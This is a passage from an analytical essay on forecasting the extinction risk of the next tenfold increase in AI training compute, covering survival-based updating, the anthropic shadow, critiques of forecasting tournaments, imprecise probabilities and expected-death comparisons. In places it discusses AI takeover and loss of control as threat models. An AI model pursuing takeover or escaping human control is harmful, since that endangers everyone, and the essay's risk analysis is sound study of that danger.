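| Even on a logarithmic scale, one unknown risk | 12.5% | 21.9% | 39.5% | 43.4% | Ninth |
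| Even on a logarithmic scale, fresh draw each time | 12.5% | 23.5% | 48.8% | 55.2% | Sixth |
| 25.5% each time (arithmetic mean of the ends) | 25.5% | 44.5% | 77.1% | 82.9% | Third |

The truth probably lies between a shared risk and a fresh draw for each increase. Successive models come from the same few companies and similar methods, but each can also do things its predecessors could not. For the two increases that seem likely by the end of 2030, the total is 21.9 percent with a shared risk and 23.5 percent with fresh draws, so the choice hardly matters. Using 7 percent per increase instead of 12.5 has a much larger effect, lowering the total to 13.5 percent.

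### Learning from safe increases

If one unknown risk governs every increase, each safe one is evidence that the risk is low, because a low risk makes survival more likely. The forecaster can find the risk of the next increase by comparing successive chances of survival:

> risk of the next increase after *n* safe ones = 1 − (average of (1 − *r*)^(*n* + 1)) / (average of (1 − *r*)^*n*)

Averaged over Tallinn's range on a logarithmic scale, the risk of the next increase starts at 12.5 percent and falls to 10.7 percent after one safe increase, 9.2 percent after two and 8.1 percent after three. If the risk of each increase is instead drawn independently from the range, the average stays at 12.5 percent, because surviving one increase is no evidence about the risk of the next.

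The definition used here allows ten years for a catastrophe, so nobody knows yet whether the 1.7 tenfold increases in training compute since GPT-4 were safe. If they were known to be safe, a forecaster might lower the estimate from 12.5 percent to about 10 percent. Suppose instead that only half of the catastrophes an increase will cause happen before the next increase begins. Surviving one increase until then would lower the estimate to 11.7 percent, compared with 10.7 percent if all of them happened by then.

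The risk may also rise with capability, in which case a weak model's good record is little evidence that a stronger one is safe. If the underlying risk were a fifth higher at the second increase than at the first, the estimate after one safe increase would be 12.8 percent, slightly above where it started. The safe first increase would lower the estimate, but the higher risk of the second would slightly more than offset that.

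Tallinn's conclusion could still follow from his 7 percent figure if the risk rose with each tenfold increase in compute. If it started at 7 percent and grew by a fifth each time, it would reach 17.4 percent at the sixth increase, and the total risk over all six would be 52.5 percent. He did not say he expected this, but his worry about AI taking over AI research would be a good reason to expect it.

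### The anthropic shadow

Another objection to learning from survival is that anyone who looks back on a series of increases must have survived them, so the record will never include an extinction, however high the risk was. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that estimating the risk of catastrophes from past frequencies systematically underestimates the risk of those that would destroy the observers. The *anthropic shadow* is the set of histories that would have left nobody to look back on them.

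Ćirković's earlier *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) illustrates the effect with a single catastrophe, such as a supervolcanic eruption, that occurs with probability *P* and that humanity survives with probability *Q*. The 2010 paper sets *P* at 50 percent and *Q* at 10 percent. With those values, 500 of 1,000 planets have an eruption, and 50 of those keep their inhabitants, as do all of the 500 without an eruption. Of the 550 inhabited planets, 50, or 1 in 11, have an eruption in their past, so the true chance of 1 in 2 is 5.5 times the frequency that the survivors find.

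If *Q*, the chance of surviving an eruption, is zero, survivors will never find an eruption in their past. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should then have no confidence in past frequencies. If they are right, the fact that humanity has not gone extinct since GPT-4 is no reason to lower an estimate of the risk.

Tegmark and Bostrom's *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005) uses evidence meant to avoid the problem. If cosmic disasters often sterilised whole regions of space, most surviving observers would live on planets that formed early. Earth formed fairly late, about 9 billion years after the Big Bang, which suggests that such disasters are rare. There is no comparable check for AI, because we can't observe the results of training runs on other planets.

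Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that estimates based on past eruptions need no correction for survivorship. Among survivors, past eruptions understate the true rate, but anyone's survival is also evidence that eruptions are rare, and the two effects cancel out. He compares making the correction to ignoring how common a disease is when interpreting a medical test.

A numerical example shows the cancellation. Suppose survivors find one eruption in 11 periods, *Q* is 10 percent, and the chance of an eruption in each period is either 1 in 2 or 1 in 11. Surviving all 11 periods is 281 times more likely at the lower rate. Among those who survive, a record of exactly one eruption is 3.9 times more likely at the higher rate, which is the effect that worries Ćirković and colleagues. Taken together, the evidence favours the lower rate by 72 to 1 (281 divided by 3.9). One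 head in 11 coin tosses favours a 1 in 11 chance of heads over a fair coin by exactly the same ratio.

Thomas also imagines a Martian, Jill, who would exist whatever happened on Earth. She can count Earth's eruptions and learn from its survival in the ordinary way. An Earthling who knows the same facts has no further evidence about volcanoes, except that he is the Earthling and she is the Martian. Thomas sees no reason why that difference should change the Earthling's estimate.

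*Against Anthropic Shadow* reaches a similar conclusion with a game of Russian roulette. A player picks at random between a gun that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000, pulls the trigger and survives. Players who keep the same gun for a second round survive both rounds about half the time, while those who switch survive both about once in 1,000 times. Surviving the first round is therefore evidence that the player picked the safer gun, and a reason to keep it. One reader objected that people can only see histories they have survived, so they should take survival for granted before they look at the record, but later withdrew the argument.

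The critics' case relies on some contested philosophy. Catastrophes affect how many people ever live, and on some theories a person should treat that number as relevant to her own place in history. Thomas thinks ordinary reasoning about chances should not depend on such theories, but acknowledges that others will disagree. *Against Anthropic Shadow* finds that the effect can appear if there are many inhabited planets and people compare themselves only with observers at the same point in history. That comparison is very specific, and it is hard to say what "the same point" would mean on another planet.

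The roulette example seems decisive for practical purposes, because a rule that makes people switch to the dangerous gun is a bad rule. The same reasoning applies to AI. If one unknown risk governed every increase, a forecaster in 2023 would have been right to plan to lower her estimate if humanity survived the next two. With Tallinn's range, the dispute is only over whether her estimate should then fall to 9.2 percent or stay at 12.5 percent. A fairly small change in the models themselves could make that much difference. *Against Anthropic Shadow* assumes in a footnote that the underlying risk has stayed about the same, which is reasonable for volcanoes but not for AI.

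## Whether the number can be justified

Averaging risks and adding them up is worthwhile only if the numbers mean something, and there are good reasons to doubt that they do. Nobody has seen a model ten times larger than today's cause a catastrophe. No accepted theory links training compute to the chance of disaster the way physics links an asteroid's size to the damage it does. The estimates therefore rest on people's feelings about the next model, which are not evidence. Tallinn would probably have given the same range of 1 to 50 percent whether the next model was going to be harmless or deadly, so the range may reflect only his ignorance.

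### Past cases, theory and judgement

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) develop this objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a forecaster can persuade a sceptic only by pointing to past cases, deriving the probability from a theory, or asking people to trust her judgement.

Past cases work well for car insurance, where the estimate might vary by 20 percent depending on which drivers the insurer uses for comparison. They work less well in politics. No country had left the eurozone by 2015, but the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studied forecasters for 20 years, pointed out that a Greek exit could still count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. Narayanan and Kapoor think past cases are far less useful still for extinction from AI, because animal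 extinctions and the industrial revolution provide no evidence about whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or keep control of it. Freitas-Groff's results range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, which gives their view some support.

Theory can replace past cases when the system is simple enough. Astronomers have seen no recent catastrophic asteroid impact, but they can estimate how often large impacts happen by extrapolating from thousands of small ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. The closest equivalent for AI is a comparison with the computing power of the brain, like those in Cotra's report. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions behind this comparison far weaker than those behind the asteroid estimates, and point out that it doesn't address loss of control. Even with a perfect estimate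 of the danger threshold, the conditional risk would still be a guess.

The remaining way to justify the number is by judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor read the explanations that forecasters gave in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and found mostly speculation that anyone might offer. One idea was that an AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally kill everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the forecasters had no special knowledge that made their hunches better than other people's.

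Their objection is partly political. A government that restricts what people may build owes them a justification, and "an expert feels that the risk is 7 percent" is a poor one. They don't object to companies or private individuals using such forecasts. The distinction between government and private use is less clear for AI than for most products, because a company that accepts a 7 percent risk of extinction accepts it for everyone else too.

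Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about how politicians interpret risk estimates. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for people whose estimates are about a thousand times lower. In such cases, an expert expresses a vague fear as a number and a politician turns it back into a vague feeling, so the number adds nothing.

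They also claim that restrictions on AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk, and whether policies should also work well if the risk turns out to be high. They answer such criticism by saying that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to limit other people's freedom, which is a reasonable principle for a government but doesn't make a catastrophe less likely.

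### Hickman's reply

Molly Hickman, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus who had worked for the tournament's organisers, replied that people make forecasts whether or not they use numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves wrote about policies that would help even if the risk were "negligible", a word that could mean 1 percent to one reader and one in a million to another.

She thinks numbers help people find out where they disagree. She imagines one person who puts the risk from AI at one in a million and another who puts it at 10 percent. An AI-assisted cyberattack then shuts down the American power grid for a day. The first person had given such an attack a 1 percent chance and now raises the one-in-a-million estimate to 1 in 1,000. The second had given it an 80 percent chance, so he moves only to 10.2 percent.

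The first person's change is actually too large. By Bayes' rule,

> P(catastrophe | attack) = P(attack | catastrophe) × P(catastrophe) / P(attack)

and since P(attack | catastrophe) can't exceed 1, an event with a 1 percent chance can raise the estimate at most a hundredfold, to 1 in 10,000. The slip helps Hickman's case more than it hurts it. If the two people had only called the risk "negligible" and "serious", nobody could have caught the mistake.

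Her best real example is the invasion of Ukraine. In December 2021 Metaculus asked its users whether Russia would invade before 2023. The combined forecast was 34 percent in mid-December, 45 percent in late January and 70 percent on 11 February, while newspapers were still publishing confident articles on both sides. Russia invaded on 24 February. But wars have happened before, troops were visibly gathering, and the question had an answer within months. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasting works for questions like that one.

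Hickman also argues that people who predict AI progress well probably understand it better, so their views on the larger risk deserve more weight. The tournament has since produced some evidence on this.

### What a track record can show

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that any track record could help with very small probabilities. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, with all probabilities equally common. One reports the true probabilities, and the other does too except that it never goes below 1 percent, even for one-in-a-million events. The first is clearly better, but they calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95 percent sure of seeing the difference under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

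Those totals are so large because the two forecasters answer different questions, so most of the difference in their scores comes from luck. If both answer the same questions, their scores differ only on events with a true probability below 1 percent, and about 100,000 forecasts would be enough under either rule. If every question were about such an event, the total would fall to roughly 1,000. An organiser could therefore catch a forecaster who habitually exaggerates rare risks, but only by deliberately choosing questions about them. Smaller probabilities need far more questions. If someone says 1 in 10,000 when the truth is one in a million, their forecasts imply about three events in 30,000 questions, so it would take about that many questions before seeing none became suspicious.

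A forecaster's record on ordinary events doesn't fill this gap. A forecaster is *calibrated* if events happen about as often as she predicts, as in the earlier rain example. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) shows that a forecaster can be calibrated in this sense and still be unreliable about extreme events. It offers a separate measure that can show whether forecasts overstate or understate the probability of extreme events. This measure can't be applied to forecasts of existential catastrophe because there are no outcomes to compare them with.

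The people who developed modern forecasting tournaments mostly agree about their limits. When Nassim Taleb and colleagues criticised Tetlock's tournament research for claiming to measure extreme risks, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) answered that this had never been the goal. The programme was meant to help intelligence analysts, which required questions that resolve quickly. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) say in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that tournaments fit existential risk badly, because feedback comes slowly and good short-term proxies for long-term events are hard to find.

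For the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts and paid them to persuade one another as well as to be accurate. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave human extinction by 2100 a 6 percent chance and the median superforecaster 1 percent. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3 percent and 0.38 percent. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12 percent or more, and another quarter gave 0.25 percent or less.

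Four months of discussion hardly changed either side's views. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if the participants had been weighing evidence impartially, but less so if they were looking for confirmation of what they already believed, which is easier when nobody will prove them wrong for decades. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and they overestimated how worried other people were.

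The choice of participants probably affected the medians too. About 42 percent of the experts and 9 percent of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long regarded AI as a leading threat. The experts' median is therefore not a neutral summary of what people who understand AI believe. This doesn't show that the experts were wrong, since people may join such a movement because its arguments are good.

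By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened on four measures of AI progress:

| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
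| Score on MMLU (questions on academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off. This is only weak evidence that the experts' higher estimates of extinction risk are also more accurate. On each question, the experts gave the outcome only two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. All four results also reflect the same unexpectedly fast improvement in language models, so they count for much less than four independent successes. And someone who correctly predicts how fast AI improves may still misjudge how dangerous it will be.

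Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about green technology. In 2024, machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risk. So far, this counts against Hickman's suggestion. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030.

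Individual participants also failed to beat two very simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. A rule of no change would assign no risk to the next tenfold increase in compute. That forecast would appear correct until the first existential catastrophe, and nobody would be able to score it afterward.

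Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy considerably. This works when people make different mistakes that cancel out. If most of them make the same mistake about AI, the median will reflect it.

### Why the estimates differ so much

*Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, starts from a survey in which AI experts put the chance of extinction within five years anywhere from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. The range is so wide partly because common knowledge sets no lower limit on a small probability, so a wrong estimate can be extremely wrong. By comparison, someone who has never looked up the population of Tanzania still knows that it is between ten thousand and a billion.

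Estimates of extinction risk can depend heavily on how the question is asked. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, and the median answer was 5 percent. In a follow-up survey, it first gave people examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2 percent to 1 in 30 million.

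titotal blames *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to whatever number one has just seen or had in mind. Percentages usually describe fairly likely events, and "1 in X" suggests lotteries. At least one of the two medians must be wrong by several orders of magnitude, and there is no way to tell from the surveys which one it is. An employee of the institute, speaking personally, thought the wording would have affected the tournament's participants less, because experts already had opinions and superforecasters are used to odds. A reader answered that the effect could be a thousand times smaller and still matter a great deal. Tallinn gave his estimate in percentages.

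Another of titotal's reasons applies directly to the bottom of Tallinn's range, and it involves an imaginary friend called Ed, who knows nothing about volcanoes and has to estimate the chance of a huge eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years. Ed thinks it would be arrogant to be 99 percent sure that there won't be one, so he says 5 percent. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. Ed has assumed that the less he knows about an event, the more likely it must be. Tallinn reasoned similarly when he said that he could not have put the risk of GPT-4 below 1 percent, and so did Dickens when he allowed 0.1 percent for each possible mistake. Tallinn's caution may be justified because, unlike Ed, he had no better figure to look up, but his 1 percent is still not a measurement.

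More data would not necessarily help. Researchers have recorded the deaths in more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, and the numbers follow a regular pattern in which larger attacks are rarer. When titotal extended this pattern to an attack that kills everyone, he got a chance of 3 in a billion over the next 50 years, but he advises against taking the estimate seriously. The data cover three orders of magnitude, and extinction is seven orders of magnitude beyond them. The exponent that describes the pattern also varied between 1.5 and 3 over the period, and over seven orders of magnitude that difference alone changes the answer by a factor of about 30 billion. Extrapolating from the harm caused by today's AI incidents to extinction has the same problem, with much less data.

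An estimate can be too low if it multiplies the probabilities of the conditions for an AI catastrophe as though they were independent, when meeting one makes the others more likely. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination, because Trump would have to survive several stages and Silver gave him a 50 percent chance at each. Trump won, and the stages were probably not independent, since whatever got him through one helped him with the next.

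People also influence one another's estimates. titotal suggests that if a well-known thinker had first said 0.1 percent instead of 5 percent, later estimates might have clustered around 0.1 percent. Agreement among people who have read one another's estimates is therefore weak evidence that those estimates are right. He concludes that estimates of existential risk are so uncertain that they are more likely to confuse people than to inform them.

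### What follows from knowing nothing

A few weeks before Tallinn's interview, the economist Tyler Cowen (2023) reached a more relaxed conclusion in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*. He wrote that nobody foresaw the long-term effects of fire or the printing press, and nobody can foresee those of AI. He therefore recommended "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario, including extinction, as a distant possibility.

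Cowen also thought that people who argue about AI become gloomy because destruction is easy to describe, while it is hard to explain how a complicated society would hold together after a great change. The longer they reason from a blank slate, the more likely disaster seems to them, whether or not it is. He rejected the idea that caution would preserve the present. In his view, the long period of American dominance and slow technological change was ending anyway, so the choice was between different kinds of upheaval, and people should "take the plunge".

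Scott Alexander (2023), in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, accused Tyler Cowen of arguing that because nobody knows what will happen, everything will be fine. Alexander asked readers to imagine a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Not knowing what the aliens wanted would not reassure anyone. Listing a hundred things they might do, including "kill all humans," would not make the chance of death 1 percent either, because the entries are not equally likely and someone could always add more.

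Base rates don't support Cowen's position either, because the answer again depends on what you compare AI with. The risk looks near zero if you compare it with a hundred major inventions, none of which caused an extinction. It looks near 100 percent if you compare it with a dozen human species that, by Alexander's account, each wiped out a less intelligent predecessor.

Alexander's logic is right, since many unlikely routes to extinction can add up to a substantial risk. Fifty independent routes with a 0.5 percent chance each would give a 22 percent chance that at least one occurs. Cowen isn't fully agnostic, since he expects the good effects of AI to considerably outweigh the bad. He makes a better point when he says that destruction is easy to imagine, and Alexander hardly answers it. This is a reason to distrust long, detailed accounts of how the next model might kill everyone, including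 the lists of possibilities behind some low estimates.

But Alexander's own numbers don't follow from uncertainty any more than Cowen's optimism does. He puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 33 percent, and says only that he has thought about the question a lot. For a statement about which one knows nothing, such as whether "bloxors" are "greeblic", he recommends 50 percent. But under this rule, someone's estimate can change with the wording of the question, even if she has learned nothing new. If she asked about each of the next two tenfold increases separately, she would give each a 50 percent risk of catastrophe, for a total of 75 percent. If she instead asked whether either increase would cause a catastrophe, she would start with 50 percent for both together, or about 29 percent for each.

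Ignorance doesn't support a claim that the risk from the next tenfold increase is below one in a million. A developer who makes that claim needs a positive argument for it, just as an engineer needs one to say a bridge is safe. Ignorance doesn't justify an estimate of 1 percent or 7 percent either. To use titotal's example, someone can know nothing about whether Vladimir Putin will die next year by slipping on a banana peel and still be sure that he won't. The risk from AI deserves a higher probability than that because there are specific reasons for concern, such as companies handing research over to systems whose goals they can't check. Those reasons have to justify the number, and they aren't precise enough to distinguish 1 percent from 7 percent.

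### Giving a range

One response is to stop giving a single figure. An *imprecise probability* is a set or range of probabilities that a person holds without favouring any value in it. Suppose one urn contains 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another contains 100 balls in an unknown mixture of the two colours. Someone who must give a single figure for the chance of drawing red will probably say 50 percent for both urns, which hides how much more she knows about the first. With imprecise probabilities, she can say 50 percent for the first and anything from 0 to 100 percent for the second.

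The range also affects how she bets. With a range of 1 to 50 percent, she would pay up to 1 cent for a ticket that returns a dollar if the event happens, and would sell one for 50 cents or more. At prices in between, she would neither buy nor sell.

Holding the range as an imprecise probability is different from spreading belief over it, which gave an average of 12.5 or 25.5 percent depending on the shape of the spread. Tallinn's remarks don't show which shape is right, and a person who holds an imprecise probability doesn't have to invent one. Narayanan and Kapoor make a related complaint that scoring rules assume a forecaster's true belief is a single value, when it is usually a wide range. They also cite Friedman and Zeckhauser, who argue that two forecasts with the same probability can mean very different things to a policymaker, because one may rest on good evidence and wide agreement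 and the other on neither.

The forecaster can still update the range on evidence by applying Bayes' rule to every probability in it. Suppose she puts the chance that the next model is dangerous at 1 to 50 percent, and the model passes the safety test described earlier, which safe models are three times as likely to pass as dangerous ones. A pass divides the odds by three at both ends, so the range becomes 0.34 to 25 percent. She now thinks the model is safer than she did before, but she is no less uncertain in relative terms, because the top of the range has gone from 50 times the bottom to 74 times. If she had begun with every probability between 0 and 100 percent, the range would stay the same after any number of tests, and she could never learn anything from them.

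A range of risk estimates settles a decision only if the limit on acceptable risk falls outside it. Miller would accept a risk of 1 in 10,000, which is far below Tallinn's range of 1 to 50 percent, so he could decide against the next increase without narrowing the range. Someone prepared to accept 5 percent could not decide. If the range also has to cover other informed people's views, it settles even fewer decisions, because the tournament's estimates of extinction from AI were so far apart that almost any limit a person might seriously propose falls between them. Cutting the range down to 1 to 50 percent makes it more useful, but someone has to judge that values below 1 percent should be left out, and the range was supposed to avoid that kind of judgement.

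### Refusing to give a number

A government with no estimate of the risk must still allow or forbid the next training run. Suppose it would accept a risk of up to 0.1 percent, but no more, for the benefits of a larger model. Even if every minister denies having a number in mind, the government is acting as though the risk were no higher than 0.1 percent if it allows the run, and as though it were higher if it forbids it.

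This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that refusing to estimate is neutral, but a decision implies only an upper or lower bound on the government's estimate, and only if the government decides by weighing risk. A government that followed Narayanan and Kapoor might allow the run because it couldn't justify a restriction to the people it would restrict, and that decision would imply nothing about how likely it thinks a catastrophe is. Even when a decision does imply a number, that number is no better founded than a stated one.

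Stating the number is useful because other people can then criticize it. titotal mentions an old essay in which Alexander defends made-up statistics, arguing that it can be better to make up a number and base a decision on it than to make up the decision itself. titotal replies that the number will then probably be a bad one, and that people should always keep track of which parts of a result come from data and which from guesses. Both points seem right, and nearly every part of an estimate for the next tenfold increase is a guess.

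### Tests for an estimate

A reader can at least check whether the person who made an estimate has a stable belief that responds to evidence. An estimate that fails this check is hardly worth arguing about, though one that passes may still be wrong.

**Anyone who gives an estimate should be able to name evidence that would halve it and evidence that would double it.** The Forecasting Research Institute had 22 people who disagreed about AI look together for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their beliefs the most. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 percent. An estimate of 7 percent for the next tenfold increase should be testable in the same way. Halving it would take a finding about half as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't.

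Today's estimate must also equal the average of the estimates the author might hold later, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose her estimate is 7 percent, and there is a 1 in 3 chance that the next round of tests will reveal something that raises it to 14. If the tests don't reveal it, she has to go down to 3.5 percent, since a third of 14 plus two thirds of 3.5 is 7. Many people can describe an incident that would raise their estimate. If they wouldn't lower it at all when the incident fails to happen, either their estimate is already too low or they aren't really using evidence.

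**The estimate should be consistent across wordings and units.** A forecaster who answers "7 percent" to one question and "1 in 10,000" to another about the same event holds two beliefs that differ by a factor of 700. It is best to ask her the questions on different days and let her do any conversion herself. She might give the chance of survival, the odds, the risk per year, or the total risk over six increases. At the pace from GPT-4 to Astra, one tenfold increase every 25 months, 7 percent per increase is about 3.4 percent a year. If she gives a total of 10 percent over six increases, she has implied 1.7 percent for each, a quarter of her original answer. Tallinn's 7 percent is inconsistent in the other direction, because it is too low for the total he expected.

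**The estimate should change with the size of the increase.** If the risk is spread evenly, 7 percent for a tenfold increase means 3.4 percent for a threefold increase and 13.5 percent for a hundredfold one. A forecaster who says 7 percent for all three is probably reacting to the words "the next model" rather than to the amount of compute. The risk doesn't have to be spread evenly. If she believes the danger threshold lies just above today's largest models, she might say 6 percent for a threefold increase, 7 for tenfold and 7.5 for a hundredfold. Those answers are consistent, and they commit her to the claim that a model only three times the size of Astra would bring most of the danger, which others can dispute much sooner.

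## Turning the probability into expected deaths

A 7 percent risk of extinction is hard to compare with a cure for cancer or a year's delay because the three are in different units. We can put them in a common unit, *expected deaths*, by multiplying the probability of each outcome by the number of people it would kill and adding up the results. With 8 billion people alive, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is 8,000 expected deaths, a 1-in-10,000 chance is 800,000, a 1 percent chance is 80 million, and Tallinn's 7 percent is 560 million.

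Any error in the probability produces a proportional error in the expected deaths. Someone who says 1 percent when the truth is 1 in 10,000 overstates the expected deaths a hundredfold. Tallinn's range of 1 to 50 percent becomes 80 million to 4 billion deaths, and the top is still 50 times the bottom. A figure like 560 million contains no more information than 7 percent, though it looks more solid because it resembles a casualty count. It is an average, not a prediction that 560 million people will die. In the simplest case, there is a 7 percent chance that everyone dies and a 93 percent chance that nobody does.

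Multiplying a probability by 8 billion gives the expected deaths only if it is the probability of extinction. If a takeover leads to extinction a quarter of the time, as Shlegeris roughly believes, a 7 percent risk of takeover means 140 million expected deaths from extinction, plus those from takeovers that kill only some people. Smaller disasters also add to the total. A 1 percent chance of an accident that kills 10 million people adds 100,000 expected deaths.

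### The price of GPT-5

Miller guessed that GPT-5 carried a 1 in 10,000 existential risk, and he would accept the same risk from each new GPT. A reader multiplied that probability by 8 billion people, which gives 800,000 expected deaths, and called the result wild. The reader wrote that anyone who thought GPT-5 was worth more than that many lives must have high expectations of it.

Another reader answered that every choice about existential risk involves a very large number of lives, and that Miller had been weighing one such risk against others. Miller had cited Toby Ord's estimates for the century, including a 1 in 30 chance of an existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic. A model that lowered that risk by 0.3 percent of its value would offset a 1 in 10,000 risk of its own. So the figure of 800,000 expected deaths isn't enough to judge a model without an estimate of its effect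 on other risks. But a model that raised the pandemic risk by 0.3 percent would double the harm. Miller thought AI was more likely to increase such risks before it decreased them, so on his own view, the comparison with other risks made GPT-5 look worse.

A third reader thought that 800,000 was far too low because it left out disasters that kill fewer than everyone. He assumed that deaths from AI follow a *Pareto distribution*, a pattern in which larger disasters are rarer at a steady rate, with an exponent of 1.6 taken from wars:

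> P(at least *x* people die) = (*m* / *x*)^1.6

Here *m* is the smallest possible number of deaths. Setting the chance that all 8 billion people die to 1 in 10,000 gives an *m* of 25.3 million. The distribution's average is 1.6 / 0.6 times *m*, which he gave as 67.6 million expected deaths.

The formula gives a probability of 1 that at least *m* people die, so he had assumed that GPT-5 was certain to kill at least 25.3 million people. About 2.1 million of his expected deaths also come from disasters that kill more people than exist. Lowering the minimum doesn't help, because with the same exponent and chance of extinction, the probability of at least a million deaths would be far above 100 percent. The pattern found in wars and Miller's 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction therefore can't both fit the same curve. The reader was right that smaller disasters belong in the sum, but their probabilities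 need separate estimates.

### The taxi and the bridge

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines sitting in a taxi with two family members as a bridge ahead begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of a crash that kills all four people in the car. Any sane passenger would decline. Häggström compares this with OpenAI's decision to release GPT-5, where the possible loss was 8 billion lives, nobody had a reliable estimate of the probability, and the company, unlike the driver, had not asked the people at risk.

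The jump is a very bad bet in expected value. If each person has 40 years left to live, a 1 percent risk of death shortens their lives by about five months on average, in return for five minutes. The average loss per person is the same if the risk applies to everyone on Earth. The taxi example therefore shows that a 1 percent risk is unacceptable for a trivial benefit, but AI might offer each person more than five months of life. Häggström acknowledges that GPT-5's benefits could be far greater than five minutes in a taxi, but he thinks the difference in what is at risk matters more.

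He calculates that a one-in-a-million risk means 8,000 expected deaths, "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". The same risk shortens each person's life by an average of 21 minutes. Both figures are correct, so someone who finds the first shocking and the second trivial hasn't yet decided how much the risk matters.

Häggström doesn't base his judgment on the product alone either. He gives the 8,000 deaths very serious weight, but he won't declare the risk forbidden because of them or calculate how large a benefit would justify it, because multiplying a very small probability by a very large loss can lead to absurd conclusions. He has no objection to a risk of 10^-30, since crossing the street probably carries a greater chance of setting off a global catastrophe, much as a driver's wrong turn in Sarajevo helped to start a world war in 1914.

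### Putting the benefits in the same unit

According to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), about 170,000 people die every day. That is 62 million a year, most of them from disease and ageing. If a more powerful AI could prevent those deaths, delaying it would cause deaths too. The table shows how long it takes, at the present rate, for deaths to match the expected number from each risk.

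| Risk of extinction | Expected deaths | Time in which as many people die now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 8,000 | 68 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | 4.7 days |
| 1% | 80 million | 1.3 years |
| 7% | 560 million | 9 years |
| 12.5% | 1 billion | 16 years |

If a larger model would immediately end all other deaths, the last column also shows the longest delay worth accepting to remove the whole risk. On that very optimistic assumption, someone who agreed with Miller's 1 in 10,000 should not wait even a week.

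Delays rarely remove the whole risk, so suppose that a year of safety work would lower the risk from 7 to 6 percent. About 62 million people would die during that year. If a safe model would have saved all of them, each loses a 93 percent chance of being saved, which comes to 58 million expected deaths. The other 7.94 billion people each gain one percentage point in their chance of survival, which prevents 79 million expected deaths. On net, the delay prevents about 22 million expected deaths. If it cut the risk by only half a point, it would prevent 40 million expected deaths, fewer than the 58 million it causes. The delay breaks even at a cut of about 0.73 percentage points.

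If the model would prevent only a tenth of deaths, waiting a year would mean about 6 million more deaths, and cutting the risk of catastrophe by 0.07 percentage points would be enough to justify the delay. Even a tenth would be extraordinary in the first year, because new drugs need trials, factories and doctors. Counting years of life instead of deaths also makes waiting more attractive, unless the medicine reverses ageing. Ordinary medicine might give an 80-year-old another ten years, while a catastrophe would take 40 from the average person.

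The example also assumes that the next tenfold increase is certain to bring the cures. Suppose the per-step risk is 1 percent because there is a 5 percent chance of crossing the danger threshold and a conditional risk of 20 percent. If the cures need a model that powerful, the chance of getting them from this increase is only 4 percent. A year's delay then causes at most 2.5 million expected deaths, and it is worth accepting if it removes about a thirtieth of the risk. People who compare a small per-step risk with the full benefits of superintelligence overlook how unlikely this increase is to bring those benefits. If danger and benefit begin at the same threshold, the chance of crossing it affects both, so it mostly cancels out of the comparison and the conditional risk matters far more.

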